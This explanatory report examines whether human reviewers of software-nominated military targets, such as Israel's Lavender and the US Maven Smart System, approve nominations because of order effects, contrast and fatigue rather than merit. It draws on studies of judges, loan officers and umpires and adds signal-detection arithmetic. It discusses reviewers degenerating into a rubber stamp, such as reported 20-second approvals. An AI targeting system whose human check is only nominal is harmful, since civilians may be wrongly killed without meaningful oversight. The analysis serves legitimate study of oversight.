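# Order effects and decision fatigue in human review of machine-nominated targets

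## How machine nominations reach a human reviewer

Order effects are changes in a judgment caused by a case's place in a sequence rather than by the case itself. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that after making many decisions, people decide worse or rely more on the easiest option. Researchers have looked for both in courts, clinics and banks. The same questions now arise in war because some militaries use software that proposes targets faster than their staffs used to find them. A person then approves or rejects the proposals one after another.

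A nomination is a person, vehicle or site that software proposes as a target and a human reviewer must approve or reject. A nomination is invalid if the reviewer should reject it, either because it is mistaken (the man is not a fighter, the building is no longer a barracks) or because the strike would be unlawful. If verdicts depend on a nomination's place in the queue, then of two people with the same evidence against them, one may live and the other die because of what the reviewer looked at just before. No public dataset of strike approvals could settle whether this happens. Most of the evidence comes from judges, loan officers, mammogram readers, baggage screeners and content moderators. How much of it applies to military reviewers depends on what their work is like, which outsiders know only in part.

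### From data to strike

The targeting tools that the United States and Israel have used in their recent wars are decision support systems, which give information to people who then decide. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes these systems from automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets by themselves.

The process has roughly six steps. Data comes in, and an algorithm scores it or matches it against a pattern. Whatever scores or matches well enough becomes a nomination. A person checks the nomination, someone with the authority approves the strike, and a crew or battery carries it out.

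The clearest public account of these steps concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, which the data company Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery for likely targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. A human analyst validates the label. In the same program, the user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other assets that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result.

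More than one person may judge a nomination. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed Maven in a series of exercises. Soldiers practised identifying potential targets, filtering them down to the lawful and valid ones, ranking those, and assigning them to firing units, while the software carried each request up the chain of command. Lawyers act as advisers. In the traditional process described in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike might be, and the commander decides. The reviewer can therefore be an analyst looking at a screen of potential targets marked with yellow boxes or a commander with a short list, and their queues are very different.

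Reviewers also work under different time limits. For targets known in advance, US air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the stage in which staffs develop, nominate and rank targets at about 24 of those hours, much of it spent on spreadsheets and slides that are hard to keep consistent with one another. An out-of-date copy can produce an invalid nomination, such as a site that has since been added to the no-strike list. Unexpected targets go through a separate, faster process called dynamic targeting. Most laboratory work on order effects applies to reviewers who see one case, decide in seconds or minutes, and then see the next. It has little bearing on a reviewer who has a day to consider a list and can go back and compare cases, or sleep on them.

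### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known description of a human reviewing machine-nominated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Lavender, an Israeli military tool, gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A companion tool, the Gospel, lists buildings. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive-unlabeled learning. The algorithm starts with people the military already suspects, finds what they have in common in surveillance data, and searches the rest of the population for the same traits. Judging by a 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, such traits might include being in a chat group with a known suspect or frequently changing phones or addresses.

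Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can be marked as a target. Lowering this threshold lengthens the reviewer's queue and, if the scores carry any information, adds weaker cases to it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also sets, in effect, the queue's error rate, which is the share of nominations that are invalid before anyone reviews them. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people.

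What happened to the names on that list is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six intelligence officers. +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on a nomination before approving it, and that many checked only that the target was a man. It also reports that they knew Lavender misidentified people in roughly 10% of cases. Longreads (2024), which reproduces part of the original article, attributes the 20 seconds to one source describing that person's own habit, so the figure is better read as testimony about a practice than as a measured average. The same passage reports that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a nomination. One officer told the Guardian of having "zero added-value as a human,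 apart from being a stamp of approval", a remark quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The officers recalled that before October 2023 several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off on it.

Ynetnews reports that the 10% figure came from a random sample of Lavender's output, which the intelligence unit checked before the army approved the tool for wide use. The figure is the error rate of the queue if the sample included only people above the threshold, but it may not be if the sample was wider. The unit checked whether each person was a militant by its own standard, which the follow-up article calls lax. A reviewer should still reject a nomination that passes this test if the strike would kill too many bystanders.

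The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It wrote that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage for every target.

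The two accounts conflict on what the tool is. Human Rights Watch points to a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described machine learning "for finding new terrorists", which is hard to reconcile with the denial. The accounts conflict less on the time spent per case. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20-second figure, and suggests that the military was describing how the process is supposed to work while the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also relays a claim by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan that lawyers and senior intelligence officers later examine the software's recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. If so, the 20-second check was not the last one. Nobody has published how often reviewers in the target room reject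 a recommendation.

Cox, a former military lawyer responding to Elliott's article, urged extreme caution with testimony from unnamed sources. That seems fair, since Fortune, which ran Meyer's piece, could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that no one can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Cox also recalled taking part in thousands of legal reviews of targets, in which raising a concern had several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians. This suggests that human review can catch problems, at least when the reviewer has the time and training to look for them.

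Drawing on Israeli air force announcements, Elliott puts the number of targets struck in the first 100 hours at 3,600, or about 36 an hour. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports more than 22,000 struck by mid-December of that year, many of them chosen, according to the military, with the Gospel's help. The military had probably examined some of the early targets before the war.

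### Maven in the Iran war

American figures are larger but come with less testimony. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports CENTCOM's count for the first two days, which is only a little higher, so either the pace fell steeply on the second day or the round numbers are imprecise. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 13,000 by April 6. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the same total for 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

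These strike counts do not show how many nominations were reviewed, because they leave out the rejected ones. Reviewers could have seen 14,000 nominations or 100,000. Some targets may not have started as machine nominations, since planners had their own lists. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, according to The Free Press Journal. Quick decisions on new cases are most likely in those strikes, but how many people reviewed them, and for how long, is not public. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) judged it unclear how, and how much, US forces were using Maven in Iran.

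Estimates of capacity come closer to the reviewer's workload. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to the reporter Katrina Manson, whose findings GZERO Media (2026) summarises. Probasco reports that army leaders have a more ambitious goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a decision means either choosing or dismissing a target. The 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people, while a comparable cell in the 2003 Iraq war had over 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but decide, each decision would get 72 seconds at the target rate. That rate is a goal rather than a recorded result. The corps did hold a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* gives its purpose as making sure that the corps's data was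 ready, which is different from testing anyone's judgment.

It is unclear whether the added speed has reduced accuracy. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. This is plausible, because analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, and software that gathers it for them could leave more time to think. But the gains that CSIS documents are in speed and staffing. Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as nominations appeared, with little view of why the software had flagged them, though this is only one person's story. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, has insisted that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but a reviewer who accepts nominations as this targeter did could meet that requirement while contributing very little to the decision.

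Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that many analysts worry more errors will get through as review time shrinks. Errors also reach the queue from outside the software. Outdated intelligence maps appear to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can err by approving an invalid nomination (a false approval) or by rejecting a valid one (a wrongful rejection). Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people look for faint or rare events, helps explain why a given reviewer makes one error more often than the other. The "signal" here is an invalid nomination rather than a valid one, because the software has already searched for targets by the time the reviewer sees a case, and the reviewer's task is to find the mistakes.

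Suppose the reviewer reduces each nomination to a single number, x, for how strongly the evidence suggests that something is wrong with it. For valid nominations, x follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For invalid ones, it follows the same curve centred on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The distance between the centres, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity, which measures how well they can tell invalid nominations from valid ones, whatever their leaning. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing.

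The reviewer rejects a nomination when the evidence of error, x, exceeds a criterion. A higher criterion therefore leads to more approvals, both correct and false, and fewer wrongful rejections.

Where should the criterion sit? Rejection is the cheaper choice when the probability that the nomination is invalid, times the cost of a false approval, exceeds the probability that it is valid, times the cost of a wrongful rejection. By Bayes' rule, that holds when the observed x is more than β times as likely to come from an invalid nomination as from a valid one, where

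β = (share valid × cost of a wrongful rejection) / (share invalid × cost of a false approval).

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio of the likelihoods at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the criterion that minimises expected cost:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

If a reviewer has d′ = 1.5, half the nominations in the queue are invalid, and the two errors are equally serious, then β = 1, its logarithm is 0, and x* = 0.75. With this criterion, the reviewer catches 77% of the invalid nominations and rejects 23% of the valid ones. No other criterion does better at this sensitivity. The table compares this reviewer with others who face the same queue.

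| Reviewer | d′ | Criterion | Invalid nominations caught | Valid nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion, equal costs | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| Readier to approve | 1.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 11% |
| Less able to tell | 1.0 | 0.75 | 60% | 23% |
| Best criterion, false approval ten times as costly | 1.5 | −0.79 | 99% | 78% |

The two middle rows show why the theory is needed. Both reviewers miss 40% of the invalid nominations, so the number of people wrongly killed would not distinguish them. But one reviewer's criterion has risen, making them readier to approve, while the other has become worse at telling valid nominations from invalid ones. Reminding reviewers of the harm a false approval does might help the first but would do little for the second.

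The last row shows how much depends on the costs, which the formula takes as given. Someone has to decide how many lawful targets are worth passing up to avoid one wrongful killing, and a commander under pressure for more targets will weigh that differently from a lawyer. An alarming approval rate may result from that decision or from a queue with few errors, so it does not by itself prove a psychological failing.

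The most important simplification in the two-curve model is probably that it treats d′ as a property of the reviewer, when much of it depends on the information on the screen. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male can catch the error when the software has mistaken a woman for a militant, but has zero sensitivity when it has mistaken a man for one, however fresh and careful the reviewer is.

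### Drift, contrast and tiredness

A reviewer who works through a queue like this may become more likely to approve nominations as the queue goes on. The reviewer may also judge each nomination against the ones before it, so that a middling case looks weak after a strong one, and may tire over a shift.

In the model, drift toward approval is a rising criterion. Contrast with earlier cases changes x, because the same file gives a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Tiredness could lower d′, and it could also shift the criterion to favor whichever verdict takes less effort. That verdict would be approval in a program where approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason.

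The causes also work over different stretches of time, and studies often fail to separate them. The previous case affects the next decision or two and can make approval more or less likely. Over a long queue these effects may cancel out, leaving the overall approval rate unchanged even though individual verdicts are wrong in both directions. The effect of the whole batch depends on its make-up, for example on how many of its nominations are invalid, and should be as strong in a rested reviewer as in a tired one. A break should undo at least some of the effect of hours worked, so the relevant unit for that effect is the session, an unbroken run of decisions between two breaks.

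In an ordinary working day, time in the session, position in the batch and the preceding case all change together. A reviewer's hundredth nomination comes late in the session, late in the batch and right after the ninety-ninth. The order is also unlikely to be random. Klare reports that commanders can have Maven rank its target lists by strategic importance. If a reviewer works down such a list, the cases at the bottom may differ from those at the top in how much intelligence supports them. Rejections could then rise through the shift only because the nominations were getting worse, even if the reviewer's judgment stayed just as good.

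## Reversing after a run of identical decisions

A researcher can tell whether one verdict has influenced the next only if cases arrive in random order or there is a separate measure of what each case deserved. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studies three such settings: American asylum courts, an experiment with Indian loan officers, and the calls of baseball umpires. In all three, people who had just approved a case were somewhat more likely to reject the next one, and vice versa, a pattern statisticians call negative autocorrelation.

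The three economists tested for it with much the same regression each time:

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁ × Y(t−1) + controls + error.

Y(t) is 1 if the person approves case t and 0 if they reject it. The coefficient b₁ is the change in the chance of approval when the previous verdict was an approval rather than a rejection. The controls are the features of the current case and, for judges and loan officers, how lenient the person usually is. The authors measured leniency from the person's other decisions, because a more common method makes the estimate of b₁ too negative. If only the merits count and the order is random, b₁ should be zero. A negative value means people alternate more than the cases warrant.

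### Asylum judges

The court data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. An applicant who loses may face prison, torture or death at home, so the stakes are closer to those of a strike than the stakes of a bank's decisions are. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival. A war abroad could send a court many similar cases at once, but that would make consecutive decisions more likely to agree, so alternation would be harder to find. The analysis also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum.

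Over the whole sample, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. Many judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, which leaves little room for the previous case to matter. Without those near-automatic decisions, the effect was 1.1 points. It was 1.6 points when the two cases also fell on the same day, and 3.3 points when both applicants had also reached the court by the same route, either by applying on their own initiative or after the government apprehended them. The headline 3.3-point figure covers about 24,000 of the 150,000 decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of the decisions in this group would have gone the other way without the effect.

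Even within that group, the effect varied widely. Judges who granted between 30% and 70% of comparable cases were about 7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous case, while the others showed almost no effect. The drop was about 6 points when consecutive applicants had the same nationality and 2 points when they did not. It was nearly 5 points for judges with less than the median eight years on the bench, and under 2 points for the rest. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next application than after two denials.

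These hearings typically last several hours, and a judge decides about two asylum cases a day. Even at that pace, the previous case affects the next decision. The judges reacted more strongly when cases were close together in time, so a reviewer who sees the next nomination within a minute could be more exposed.

### Loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran with 188 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The officers judged real applications that banks had already processed, six to a session, in a computer-randomised order. A loan counted as good if the bank had approved it and the borrower had not defaulted, and as bad otherwise. The officers' decisions were correct about 65% of the time.

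The loan officers' task is the closest of the three to reviewing nominations. The officers read files on a screen, spent an average of three and a half minutes on each, and had to take them in the order given. But they knew that their decisions would not affect any real borrower.

The experimenters assigned three pay schemes at random. Flat pay gave an officer 20 rupees for every loan approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for any rejection and nothing for approving a bad loan. The strongest paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and took away 100 for approving a bad one. Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Under the other two schemes, the effect was too small to detect.

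Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the drop was 23 points under flat pay and about 5 points under the accuracy schemes. The paper's most dramatic estimate, that the previous verdict reversed up to 9% of decisions, is based on the 23-point drop. That estimate is shaky because, judging by the sample sizes, it rests on fewer than 300 decisions, and the margin of error puts the drop anywhere from about 10 to 35 points. Flat pay is also an odd scheme, since it rewards approval whatever the loan's merits. A unit that counted approved targets and never checked them would have similar incentives.

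Not every reversed decision is a mistake, because people who are often wrong will sometimes change a wrong verdict to a right one. Chen and colleagues calculate the net increase in mistakes as (2A − 1)R / (1 − 2R), where R is the share of decisions that are reversed and A is the share that are correct. With R at 9% and A at 66%, the accuracy of the flat-pay group as a whole, the increase is about 3.5% of decisions.

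The experiment had a flaw that might have produced alternation by itself. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this could correctly expect a bad loan after several good ones. But the experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. Officers who stood to earn more for accuracy also had more reason to exploit the pattern, yet they alternated less. An officer who judged each file on its merits would also alternate a little in such sessions, but the officers' verdicts were so weakly related to loan quality that this would explain only about half a point of the 8.

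Officers who took longer over a file were less affected by the previous one. The fitted relationship implies a drop of about 13 points for a file viewed for one minute and no drop for one viewed for about four and a half minutes. The officers set their own pace, so this does not prove that making a hasty reviewer slow down would help. It is still a reason to worry about decisions made in 20 seconds, the time an Israeli officer described for Lavender's nominations.

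### Baseball umpires

When a batter does not swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it did not. The order of pitches is not random, because pitchers respond to the state of the game. But cameras record where each pitch crossed the plate to within a square centimetre, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in practically the same place. They had about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012.

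On consecutive pitches, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. Only a pitch's location should determine the call, so these differences are mistakes. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a strike after a called strike, so the pitches cannot explain this pattern.

Among umpires, the effect was much larger on close calls, at 3.5 percentage points for pitches within an inch and a half of the zone's edge and 0.2 for obvious ones. More accurate umpires were less susceptible. The effect was slightly stronger at moments that mattered more to the result of the game. This is a reason to doubt that the gravity of a decision to strike a target would be enough to stop the previous case from influencing a reviewer.

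### The gambler's fallacy as a shifted prior

Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite more likely even when the outcomes are independent. A gambler who has seen four heads in a row feels that tails is due. A judge who has granted two applications may expect, before opening the next file, that the application will be weak.

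Their model adapts one by the economist Matthew Rabin. The person imagines drawing cases from a small urn that contains the usual mix of good and bad, without putting any back. Each good case drawn therefore leaves a larger share of bad ones in the urn. In reality the cases are independent and the mix stays the same. The fallacy is stronger when the imagined urn is smaller.

That expectation is the person's prior. The person then examines the case, gets a noisy reading of its merits, and decides using both. The clearer the reading, the less the prior counts, which fits the finding that umpires are almost unaffected on obvious pitches. This may also explain why experienced judges alternate less. They could be just as prone to the fallacy as less experienced judges but better at reading a case, or at least more confident in their reading.

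In the two-curve model of a reviewer, the noisy reading is x, the apparent evidence that something is wrong with a nomination. The prior enters through the criterion, because β depends on the share of nominations that the reviewer believes to be invalid. Take a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who treats both errors as equally costly and expects 10% of nominations to be invalid. Then β = 0.9/0.1 = 9, and

x* = 0.75 + ln(9)/1.5 ≈ 2.21.

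This reviewer catches 24% of the invalid nominations and wrongly rejects 1.3% of the valid ones. If, after a run of approvals, the reviewer feels an error is due and expects 15% of nominations to be invalid, β drops to 5.67 and the criterion to 1.91. The reviewer then catches 34% of invalid nominations and wrongly rejects 2.8% of valid ones, although neither sensitivity nor the share of invalid nominations in the queue has changed.

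If 100 nominations in every 1,000 are invalid, the shift toward rejection catches about 10 more of them but also rejects about 13 more valid targets. This is a small loss if the two errors are equally serious. If killing the wrong person is much worse than passing up a target, the reviewer was too lenient to begin with, and the fallacy happens to push decisions in the right direction. But the same fallacy makes the reviewer less careful after a run of rejections. A person wrongly nominated at that point is more likely to be approved as a target than someone with an identical file who came up after a run of approvals.

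### Quotas, learning, fairness and contrast

People might also alternate because they have a quota. None of the three groups had an official one, but a judge might privately feel that a certain number of grants is enough. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing people who had approved exactly one of their last two cases. A quota should have the same effect whichever of the two they had approved. But judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the more recent case rather than the earlier one, and umpires showed the same pattern. Loan officers did not, so a private quota remains more plausible for them.

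Learning could produce a similar pattern. A person who aims to approve about a third of cases, but is unsure how strict to be, might become stricter after each approval. This seems unlikely for people with years of practice, and umpires have a zone fixed by rule rather than a target rate. Umpires do adjust when they are corrected. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge calls and have cameras settle them. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cameras overturned 4,525 of 8,447 challenged calls. Umpires then shifted their calls near the edge of the zone where they had been wrong, though the change did not consistently last into the next game. The paper examines responses to being overruled rather than the influence of an ordinary preceding call, and the umpires in the earlier data received no such immediate correction.

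A decision-maker might understand chance but still alternate decisions to look fair to people who don't. The loan experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, because nobody outside it would see the order of an officer's verdicts. But it can't rule out the motive for judges or umpires, who do have an audience, and the umpires' effect was somewhat stronger in the best-attended games. A reviewer whose commander can see forty approvals in a row could have the same motive.

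Umpires alternated more after correct calls, where the effect was 1.8 points, than after incorrect ones, where it was 0.7. If they were alternating to make amends to a team after a doubtful call, the effect should have been larger after their mistakes.

Chen and colleagues could not rule out one explanation, contrast, in which a case looks weak because the one before it was strong. If contrast were at work, the strength of the previous case should affect the next decision even after accounting for the previous verdict. It did not reliably do so for judges and loan officers, but the available measures of strength were rough. Verdicts alone cannot show whether a person expected a weak case before opening the file or found it weak by comparison afterwards.

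### Belief or choice?

In laboratory studies, researchers can ask people what they expect, which they cannot learn from court records. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, showed 750 American adults independent random sequences. Participants who had to name the next outcome committed the fallacy, but those who gave a probability for it apparently did not. The researchers concluded that people judge the odds soundly and that the error arises when they choose an answer.

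That conclusion has not held up well. If it were right, the shifted prior would be the wrong model, and a targeting program might avoid the problem by asking reviewers for a probability instead of a verdict. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results from the same data and agreed that the two kinds of answer differ. But when they looked at how people responded to the last draw, they found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities too, and the effect grew with the length of the streak. Another reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, reached the same conclusion. It also found that a version of a later model by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos accounts reasonably well for both kinds of answer. Beliefs about the odds therefore still seem to be part of the explanation.

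Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that sensible reasoners who do not know how a process works will tend to commit the fallacy. As they watch a truly random sequence, they rule out the hypothesis that it runs in streaks sooner than the hypothesis that it switches too often. They expect a switch after a short streak but a continuation after a long one, so a reviewer might react differently to three approvals in a row than to thirty.

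Whether people expect a streak to continue also depends on what they believe is producing it. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, ran six experiments in which the outcomes came from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. Participants mostly expected streaks to continue, especially longer ones. They tended to expect a reversal only when they knew that the source was a random device with even odds.

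*Hot Hands or Cold Bots* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested the case nearest to machine nomination. In the study, 900 people saw identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to dice, human forecasters or an AI model. Recent successes made people in the dice group noticeably less willing to count on another, but this reaction was much weaker for the AI and the human forecasters. A mostly successful record raised confidence in the AI almost as much as in a human. People counted on the AI's next prediction about 80% of the time after such a record, compared with just over 20% after a record of mostly failures.

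### When nearly every verdict is an approval

Most of the strong results come from people who approved about half their cases. A reviewer of machine nominations may approve nearly all of them, which would probably make the effect smaller. Chen and colleagues estimate the share of decisions reversed as −2 × b₁ × a(1 − a), where a is the approval rate. Using the judges' b₁ of −3.3 percentage points, this gives about 1.6% of decisions at a 50% approval rate and 0.3% at 95%. b₁ may also be closer to zero for a reviewer who approves nearly everything, since judges with extreme grant rates showed no sign of alternating.

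Even if the effect is small on average, it could be a problem after an invalid nomination. Suppose the reviewer imagines drawing from an urn of 20 nominations, two of them invalid. Removing an invalid nomination halves the number of errors left, while removing a valid one barely changes the mix. The table shows the results for the same reviewer, with d′ = 1.5 and equal costs, if the true error rate stays at 10%.

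| Verdicts just given | Error rate the reviewer expects | Invalid nominations caught | Valid nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 24% | 1.3% |
| One approval | 10.5% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Two approvals | 11.1% | 26% | 1.6% |
| One rejection | 5.3% | 12% | 0.4% |

Under this model, a short run of approvals barely changes the chance of catching an error in the next nomination, while a single rejection halves it. The average effect is small because few nominations in such a queue follow a rejection.

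It is uncertain whether real reviewers would relax after a rejection. Participants in Herold and colleagues' experiment expected more failures from an AI after seeing it fail, so a reviewer who has just caught an error might become more suspicious. The reaction matters most if errors cluster. One outdated map or one phone number assigned to the wrong man could put several invalid nominations next to each other in the queue. A reviewer who takes the first rejection as a warning may catch the others, while one who feels that the bad case is out of the way is more likely to approve them.

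## Comparing each case with the ones before it

A contrast effect can produce the same alternating verdicts as the gambler's fallacy, but it changes how a file looks to the reviewer rather than what the reviewer expects before opening it. A reviewer who has just approved the nomination of a well-documented commander may find the next file thin by comparison, even without expecting anything in particular of it. In the two-curve model, contrast changes x rather than the criterion. Teaching reviewers about chance might correct the gambler's fallacy, but it would probably do little about contrast.

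Verdicts alone rarely show whether a reviewer is contrasting cases or committing the gambler's fallacy. Even with a perfect measure of the previous case's strength, Chen and colleagues might not have been able to tell whether contrast was at work, because strength also matters in Rabin and Vayanos's version of the fallacy, where people react more to an approval they feel sure of. Runs of verdicts are not decisive either. If people compare each case only with the previous one, earlier cases should have no effect, whereas the fallacy should grow with the length of the run. But someone who still partly remembers an earlier case would react to the run as well. The fallacy can even cause contrast, since a reviewer who expects a weak file may judge it weak.

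### Earnings news and speed dates

Stock prices can help avoid this problem because they reflect what investors expect before news arrives. Hartzmark and Shue (2017), in *A Tough Act to Follow*, studied 75,897 quarterly earnings announcements by US-listed firms between 1984 and 2013. They measured each firm's surprise, the gap between its reported profit and what analysts had forecast, and compared firms that had similar surprises but reported after either good or bad news from large companies. Firms usually set their reporting dates weeks ahead, so they have little control over whose results come out the day before.

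Investors reacted less favourably to the same news when the previous day's had been good. Returns were 0.53 percentage points lower after the best tenth of previous-day surprises than after the worst tenth. The error appeared only once investors saw the second firm's results, as a contrast effect predicts. Under the gambler's fallacy, good news on Monday would have made investors expect worse from Tuesday's firms, and those firms' prices would have fallen on Monday. News from two or three days earlier had no detectable effect, and the mispricing disappeared within about 50 trading days.

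The shift was roughly the same size whether a firm's own news was good or bad. In a queue of yes-or-no decisions, an equal shift in every impression would change only the close verdicts. A reviewer could therefore handle all the obvious cases correctly and still be badly affected by contrast. But a market price combines many people's reactions, so the half-point figure gives little idea of how large the effect would be in one reviewer.

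Speed dating is closer to a queue, since each participant meets a series of people and says yes or no to each. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that participants were less likely to say yes to a partner when the previous one was more attractive. Only recent partners mattered, which is evidence against explaining the effect by a private quota or learning. The effect was larger for moderately attractive partners, which would fit with contrast mainly deciding close cases. Almost all of the effect came from the men, so reviewers may not all be equally prone to it.

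### Judging crimes

In the classic experiment on crime, by the psychologists Albert Pepitone and Mark DiNubile (1976), participants judged a crime to be less severe after reading about a very serious one, according to Hartzmark and Shue's summary. But at least one later experiment, which paired assault and murder cases in a similar way, found no such effect on judged severity.

Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, used a longer sequence. They gave 152 Spanish students five crimes to sentence, one at a time. The fifth was always the same violent robbery, for which students could choose 12 to 36 months. Half the students first sentenced four fairly serious crimes, including negligent homicide, and the other half sentenced four milder ones. Those who had seen the serious crimes chose 12 or 16 months for the robbery more often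 than the others, and 32 or 36 months less often.

People may still compare cases when told to judge each one alone. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch 2017) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Allen Parducci had two groups of students each rate the wrongness of 18 acts. Six acts were on both lists, and the other twelve were mild on one list (cheating at solitaire) and grave on the other (using guns on striking workers). Parducci told the students to rate each act as if it were the only one, but those given the grave list rated the shared acts more leniently than those given the mild list.

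One explanation is that people judge a case by its rank among the others they have in mind. *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown, 2013) develops such a model for crimes and punishments. Under this model, the whole queue affects the judgment, as well as the previous case. If a lower nomination threshold fills the queue with weak leads, a middling nomination ranks higher, and the reviewer might approve it although the evidence against the person is the same.

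In *Relative Judgments* (2016), Leibovitch tested whether the make-up of a caseload affects real judges. Pennsylvania gives every offence a gravity score from 1 to 14, and its courts assign cases to judges at random. Over a long period each judge should therefore get a similar mix, but over a few months some will draw more serious cases by luck. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who had started in the same district and year, one with a run of serious cases and the other with a run of mild ones. Their caseloads had evened out after about three months, and Leibovitch compared the sentences they gave from then on.

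The judges who had started with milder cases gave sentences two months longer on average, or 25% of the eight-month mean. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to sentence in the aggravated range of the state's guidelines or above the guidelines. The difference took about six months to fade.

This is good evidence that caseloads affect judgment, because chance determined which cases each judge saw. It is weaker evidence of contrast in the narrow sense. A new judge who has seen only minor offences may not yet know what a typical offence looks like, and so might be learning reasonably from an unrepresentative sample. New reviewers would have the same difficulty. One who trained on weak leads could find an ordinary nomination impressive for weeks.

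If reviewers always handle the same kind of case, the difference might not fade. Leibovitch points to Chicago, where in 2010 separate judges handled misdemeanour and felony domestic violence cases, and sentences for misdemeanours sometimes exceeded those for felonies involving similar conduct. A targeting cell that handled only low-ranking suspects could similarly mistake the most senior of them for a major figure.

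### The usual mix, every day

People may also expect each day's or batch's cases to produce the usual mix of verdicts, which is called narrow bracketing. An interviewer who normally recommends half of all applicants may hesitate to recommend five in one day, even if all five are excellent.

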